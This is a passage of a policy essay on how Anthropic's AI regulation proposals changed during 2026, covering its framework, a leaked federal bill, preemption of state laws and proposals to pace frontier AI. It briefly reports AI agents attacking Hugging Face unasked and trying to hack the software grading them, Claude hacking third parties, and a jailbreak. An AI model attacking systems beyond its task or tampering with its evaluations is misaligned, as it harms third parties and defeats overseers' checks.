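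### The June framework

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepted that transparency was inadequate, writing of the measures Anthropic had supported until then, "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." The main new evidence was Claude Mythos Preview. In a summary published with the essay, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei expected biological risks to follow soon and thought serious loss-of-control risks might come soon after. He also promised substantial money to support the proposals.

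Anthropic (2026) gave the details in a separate document, the Advanced AI Framework, which proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Mowshowitz thought these financial thresholds would mostly determine which developers the rules covered. He worried that the computing threshold, a tenth of the one in SB 53, would cause an outcry for no benefit.

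These developers would have to test for the four dangers that Amodei listed in the essay: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, have access to the company's most capable models, and publish a review of whether the company's conclusions were sound. Anthropic suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, to stop companies from choosing lenient ones.

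A government agency could step in under any of four conditions:

- the developer had not completed or published the required documents
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the risk assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer had corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use.

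The framework was a large change from 2024, when Anthropic wanted to remove the proposed state agency from SB 1047 and resisted most enforcement before harm occurred. It was still weaker than Amodei's comparison with aviation suggests. An airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers, but the framework does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Anthropic also presented the agency's powers as options that legislators could mix, and said that they might begin with a lighter version, so a legislature could follow the framework and adopt only fines. Mowshowitz described the proposal as "a prior restraint licensing regime", which fits the essay better than the framework.

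Anthropic also set stricter conditions for preemption. In June 2025 Amodei had suggested that a federal disclosure standard could supersede state laws. A year later Anthropic said that Congress should override them only with a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only for the specific functions that the federal law covered. States would keep full authority over everything else, and complying with federal rules would not give a company immunity from state claims. Mowshowitz strongly agreed that preemption should be this narrow. The draft bill that Anthropic based on the framework would test that position in the autumn.

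### The withdrawal of Claude Fable

Shortly after the essay appeared, the White House imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials cited a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Mowshowitz wrote that the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to fix insecure code, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could easily find the same weaknesses. He also wrote that Anthropic had told the government about its plans and got approval before the release.

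Mowshowitz disagreed with people who said Anthropic had asked for this kind of treatment, and the framework supports him. Its suggested safeguards include limiting the agency to acting on the listed violations and requiring it to go through the courts. He doubted that such safeguards would hold. The framework would let legislators allow emergency action against "imminent" risks, and the government had just shut Fable down with 90 minutes' notice when, in his view, no risk was imminent. The episode supports Anthropic's old worry about giving officials wide discretion. But the White House used powers it already had, so asking for weak AI laws had not protected Anthropic.

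### Mowshowitz's verdict

Mowshowitz found the policies in Amodei's essay "net useful on the margin" and was grateful that Anthropic had worked out the details of the framework. He called the framework "far from sufficient" and noted that Anthropic acknowledged this. His most serious objection was that the proposals "entirely ignore internal development and deployment", since a company could do great damage with a superintelligent model it never released. "Entirely" is an overstatement, because the framework's risk reports would have to cover any model used internally that was substantially riskier than those on sale, and its security rules would apply to the whole development process. But the remedies refer only to "deployment", and Anthropic did not say whether that includes a company's own use. An evaluator might therefore warn the public about a dangerous internal model that the agency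 had no clear power to stop.

He was also disappointed by how little Anthropic offered on preparing society for loss of control and automated research, which he considers the biggest risks. The framework has pages of measures against biological attacks and hacking, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling respirators. It has one paragraph on loss of control and automated research. That paragraph mentions detecting, containing and shutting down AI systems that escape their developers' control, and promises more research. He wanted at least a commitment to look for such systems, and to stop them by default if nobody had a better idea.

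He called the essay "a step back in terms of real talk about our biggest problems". Soares complained that it had only "one throwaway line" on loss of control. Amodei raised the subject several times, and wrote that AI might "perhaps relatively soon" threaten humanity and need tougher rules than he was proposing. But each mention was brief, while he gave whole sections to medical regulation and the leadership of democracies. A quick reader could easily miss that he thought extinction was possible.

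The June proposals answer part of the mismatch argument. In January, Mowshowitz had worried that Anthropic's reluctance would continue, but within five months Anthropic was asking for a power to block releases. That makes it more believable that Anthropic had always meant transparency as a first step. Amodei also admitted that the earlier measures were "not enough", as Mowshowitz had said since 2024, though this doesn't show that Anthropic could have got more by asking.

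The argument still applies to loss of control. Amodei changed his position after a model showed that it could find dangerous software flaws, which researchers can count and companies can often fix. He still wrote of stronger rules, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves." A model hiding hostile goals might give no such demonstration before it was too late to regulate it.

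## September to December 2026: the leaked draft bill, preemption and pacing

### The September essay

In January Amodei had called it "fundamentally untenable" to slow AI substantially. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies must slow down, and gave two reasons (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which provides infrastructure for AI developers. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* puts the number of agents at 700. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and they also tried to hack the software that graded their performance. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned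 but more capable swarm could take over the internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The attack gave Amodei evidence about loss of control, a risk his June proposals had treated only briefly. He now proposed three steps. First, AI companies would accept embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this at once and wanted governments to require it of the others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. None of this would stop companies from training new models. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

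Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he didn't want the industry to police itself, and he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. That is a good objection to an agreement among companies, but a weaker one to a law.

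In January Mowshowitz had complained that Amodei didn't discuss building the capacity to slow down later. The September essay did discuss it, but left most of the legislation to be worked out.

### The leaked draft

Anthropic was meanwhile showing a draft federal bill to congressional offices. Politico obtained the draft and reported on it on 16 October. A company spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft was weaker than the framework in several places.

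The draft relied on independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each company and its frontier models. The company could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. In June Anthropic had suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign good ones at random. Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft contained no standards or licences for evaluators and let them certify themselves. He quoted Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

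To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case even if an evaluator had already reported the danger, and the judge would not have to defer to either. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, noticed that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model alone.

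The word "imminent" moved Anthropic back towards its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, which had included a similar test. The June framework had required only a significant risk. In September, Amodei had described a swarm able to take over the internet, which he thought might be 6 to 12 months away. A judge could reasonably decide that a risk so far off was not imminent, and by the time it was, Commerce might have very little time to prove its case.

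The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in Illinois, while leaving child safety and some other subjects to the states. According to Hashim, it would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Mowshowitz called the draft a variation on the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluation and override much the same state laws. The FRONTIER Act has stricter rules on who may be an evaluator and doesn't stop states from suspending models. Anthropic's draft has better provisions on company security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research.

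The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, whose preemption clause had already divided people. The clause was to last three years and focused on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought that, as written, its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

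Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reached a similar view of Anthropic's draft, writing that it was "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would preempt so much state law. This may seem too harsh, since trading laws as modest as SB 53 and the final RAISE Act for a federal power to block dangerous models looks like a gain.

The exchange looks worse when future state laws are included. Hashim thought stronger ones were imminent, and the draft would have ruled them out. The draft also gave Commerce no authority to set standards for evaluators or to decide what makes a model safe, so only Congress could have tightened the rules. The new blocking power added less than it seemed to, because the White House had forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable in June under powers it already had. Calvin argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order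 against a model than existing law does.

Mowshowitz was right to say "not clearly". Governors had so far vetoed or weakened the strongest state bills. Little would have been lost by preempting state laws if they kept doing so, but a lot if the Hugging Face attack had made them more willing to sign strong bills.

In his first post on the draft, on 17 October, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. Hashim, who quotes the line, also thought the company was protecting itself from a capricious administration. The fear is understandable after the Fable episode, and it is a good reason to let courts review a blocking order quickly, but a poor reason to set conditions the government could seldom meet.

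### Anthropic's defence of the draft

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026) replied to him point by point on 20 October in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the June framework as a bill. The draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and the company was still working out whether and how to turn the newer ideas about pacing into law. Mowshowitz accepted that nobody circulates an ideal law. But a circulated bill shows what its author is asking for, and he concluded that Anthropic was "roughly fine with compromise I would now find unacceptable". This is his best point against the draft, because SB 1047, SB 53 and RAISE all became weaker in the legislature or the governor's office, so a company that starts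 with a compromise is likely to end up with less.

On preemption, Cimino said that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state safety laws only with "a very strong federal standard". That doesn't quite match Amodei's June 2025 offer, which asked only for disclosure in return for preemption. Cimino still thought common federal rules made sense for public disclosure and incident reporting, and he noted that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that didn't limit regulation somewhere. But he promised to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, took this as a promise to rewrite part of the bill. Mowshowitz thought Cimino's response was better than standing by the preemption clause, but still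 unacceptable, because the draft fell far short of a very strong standard.

They disagreed more sharply about blocking models. Cimino wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical hazards, while guarding against abuse. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He noted that even American workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards, through a formal process that the company could quickly challenge. He took the risk of abuse seriously, especially the use of threats, but thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first. An order that lapsed after a few days unless a judge renewed it would partly address both men's concerns.

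Cimino also said the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion came directly from California law. They did, but SB 53 uses them to define the disasters a company must plan for. The draft used them to determine when the government could stop a model, so setting them too high would do more damage there. Cimino agreed it was probably time to re-evaluate them. Mowshowitz replied that such thresholds had always been a compromise with industry, and that the balance of power had changed now that people could point to real incidents such as the one at Hugging Face.

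### Calvin's list and Amodei's answer

Calvin was not satisfied with Cimino's response. He listed nine things Anthropic had done over the past year and asked, in effect, what sort of company it was. Four were about speed: an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion in computing power, heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks. Two were about safety policies: version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules for models used internally. The other three were things it had said or sent to outsiders: a letter to Congress, later partly withdrawn, that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked third parties; the comment that "you can't do safety from second place"; and the draft bill.

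Amodei replied at length in public. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei considered the first four items ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and defended the two policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better, including the bill. He then gave his own list of decisions that had lost the company money or political goodwill, such as strict biological safeguards, the delay of Mythos, a dispute with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.

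Amodei also listed SB 53, writing that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed and that other parties had been "the limiting factor". This is plausible, because SB 53 left out the liability provision that Anthropic had called the core of its 2024 proposal. But he did not say there which provisions the company had argued for, and others had already weakened the bill by the time Anthropic publicly endorsed it in September 2025. If the claim is true, Mowshowitz's picture of a company that resists nearly every strong rule is unfair for 2025. It would also mean that Anthropic argued for more in private than most of the public could see, which is close to Mowshowitz's complaint that the company doesn't say plainly what is needed.

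Mowshowitz called it "amazingly great" that Amodei had answered in such detail. He agreed that the decisions on Amodei's list had been costly and didn't suspect a scheme behind any of them, though he thought other considerations had left Anthropic little choice in several cases. He wrote that a company can be "the best given the alternatives" and still "insufficient to meet the moment". In his view, which of these matters more depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If careful operations and a sincere concern for safety are enough, Anthropic has some things to fix but could succeed. If the problem is much harder than that, the outlook is grim for everyone, including Anthropic.

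### The November principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) took the optimistic side of that question, writing that the risks could never be zero but that the right choices could make them "very small". The essay appeared on 30 November, after elections had given Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) thought that Democrats could push a bill through even if the White House was unenthusiastic.

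Amodei wanted any federal law to have at least five elements:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a new frontier model whenever they began training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give them roughly employee-like access.
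4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei favoured blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could also block a model that a company was training or using internally. The new principles largely meet Mowshowitz's most serious objection from June, that Anthropic's proposals ignored such models. They also answer his October complaint that the government would depend on an evaluator the company had picked.

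| | June framework | October draft | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws on frontier AI | Congress overrides them only where an equally strong federal law applies | Congress overrides them and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | States may go further in most areas |
| Outside evaluators | Agencies could rate evaluators and assign them at random | Evaluators certify themselves | Agencies test models or license the testers |
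| Grounds for blocking a model | A significant risk of catastrophe, or failure to follow the rules | A court finds an imminent risk above the thresholds | An unacceptable risk, after a set administrative process |

Anthropic explained only part of the change on state laws. In October Cimino had said that the preemption language was not precise enough and did not match the framework's intentions. Imprecision might explain an overly broad clause, but the draft's ban on state suspensions looks deliberate. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's passage on preemption, in which he recalled his fight against the 2025 moratorium and did not mention the draft. He gave "the urgency of the situation today" as his reason for making federal law mainly a floor.

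The two positions may also be closer than they appear. Amodei would let states go further in "most areas", and Cimino had singled out disclosure and incident reporting for common federal rules. Those are the main subjects of SB 53 and RAISE, so a bill could follow the November essay and still override much of both laws. Only the text of a new bill would show which areas Amodei meant to exclude.

Mowshowitz strongly agreed with him on preemption. He would allow a federal law to override state rules only on the specific things it already covers, and was more open to preemption on ordinary questions such as deepfakes, content labelling and child safety. The October draft had done nearly the opposite, overriding state laws on frontier AI and leaving those on child safety in place.

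Mowshowitz also strongly agreed with Amodei on liability. Amodei wrote that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Amodei added that liability alone could not ensure safety, a point Mowshowitz had made against Anthropic in 2024.

The rest of the December post is more critical. Mowshowitz found it frustrating that Amodei asserted, without much argument, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their job. Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", is to stay at the frontier and set an example that competitors will copy. Mowshowitz replied that this also encourages them to race towards superintelligence. He considers Anthropic's "top", the safety standard it sets for the industry, "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the strategy's benefits don't justify the racing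 it encourages. He still supports Anthropic's position on state laws and lawsuits.

On China, Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and he supported three chip bills that Amodei had endorsed, though he had not read them in full. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks these precautions won't be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. His group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate such a deal. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

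Lifland supports the first three principles and likes the waiting period, but wants it longer. He also prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, because he thinks judging whether each model is safe enough is currently too hard. In his group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applying to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI able to do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

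Anthropic's voluntary steps would do less. It promised to try a 14-day wait, which in the model leads to delays of about two and four weeks if the company keeps it up. It also postponed a large training run by six weeks, but the modeled delay is only two or three days because other research continues in the meantime. All these estimates are very uncertain, but they are far below the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Most of that time would have to come from a much longer waiting period or from the fifth principle.
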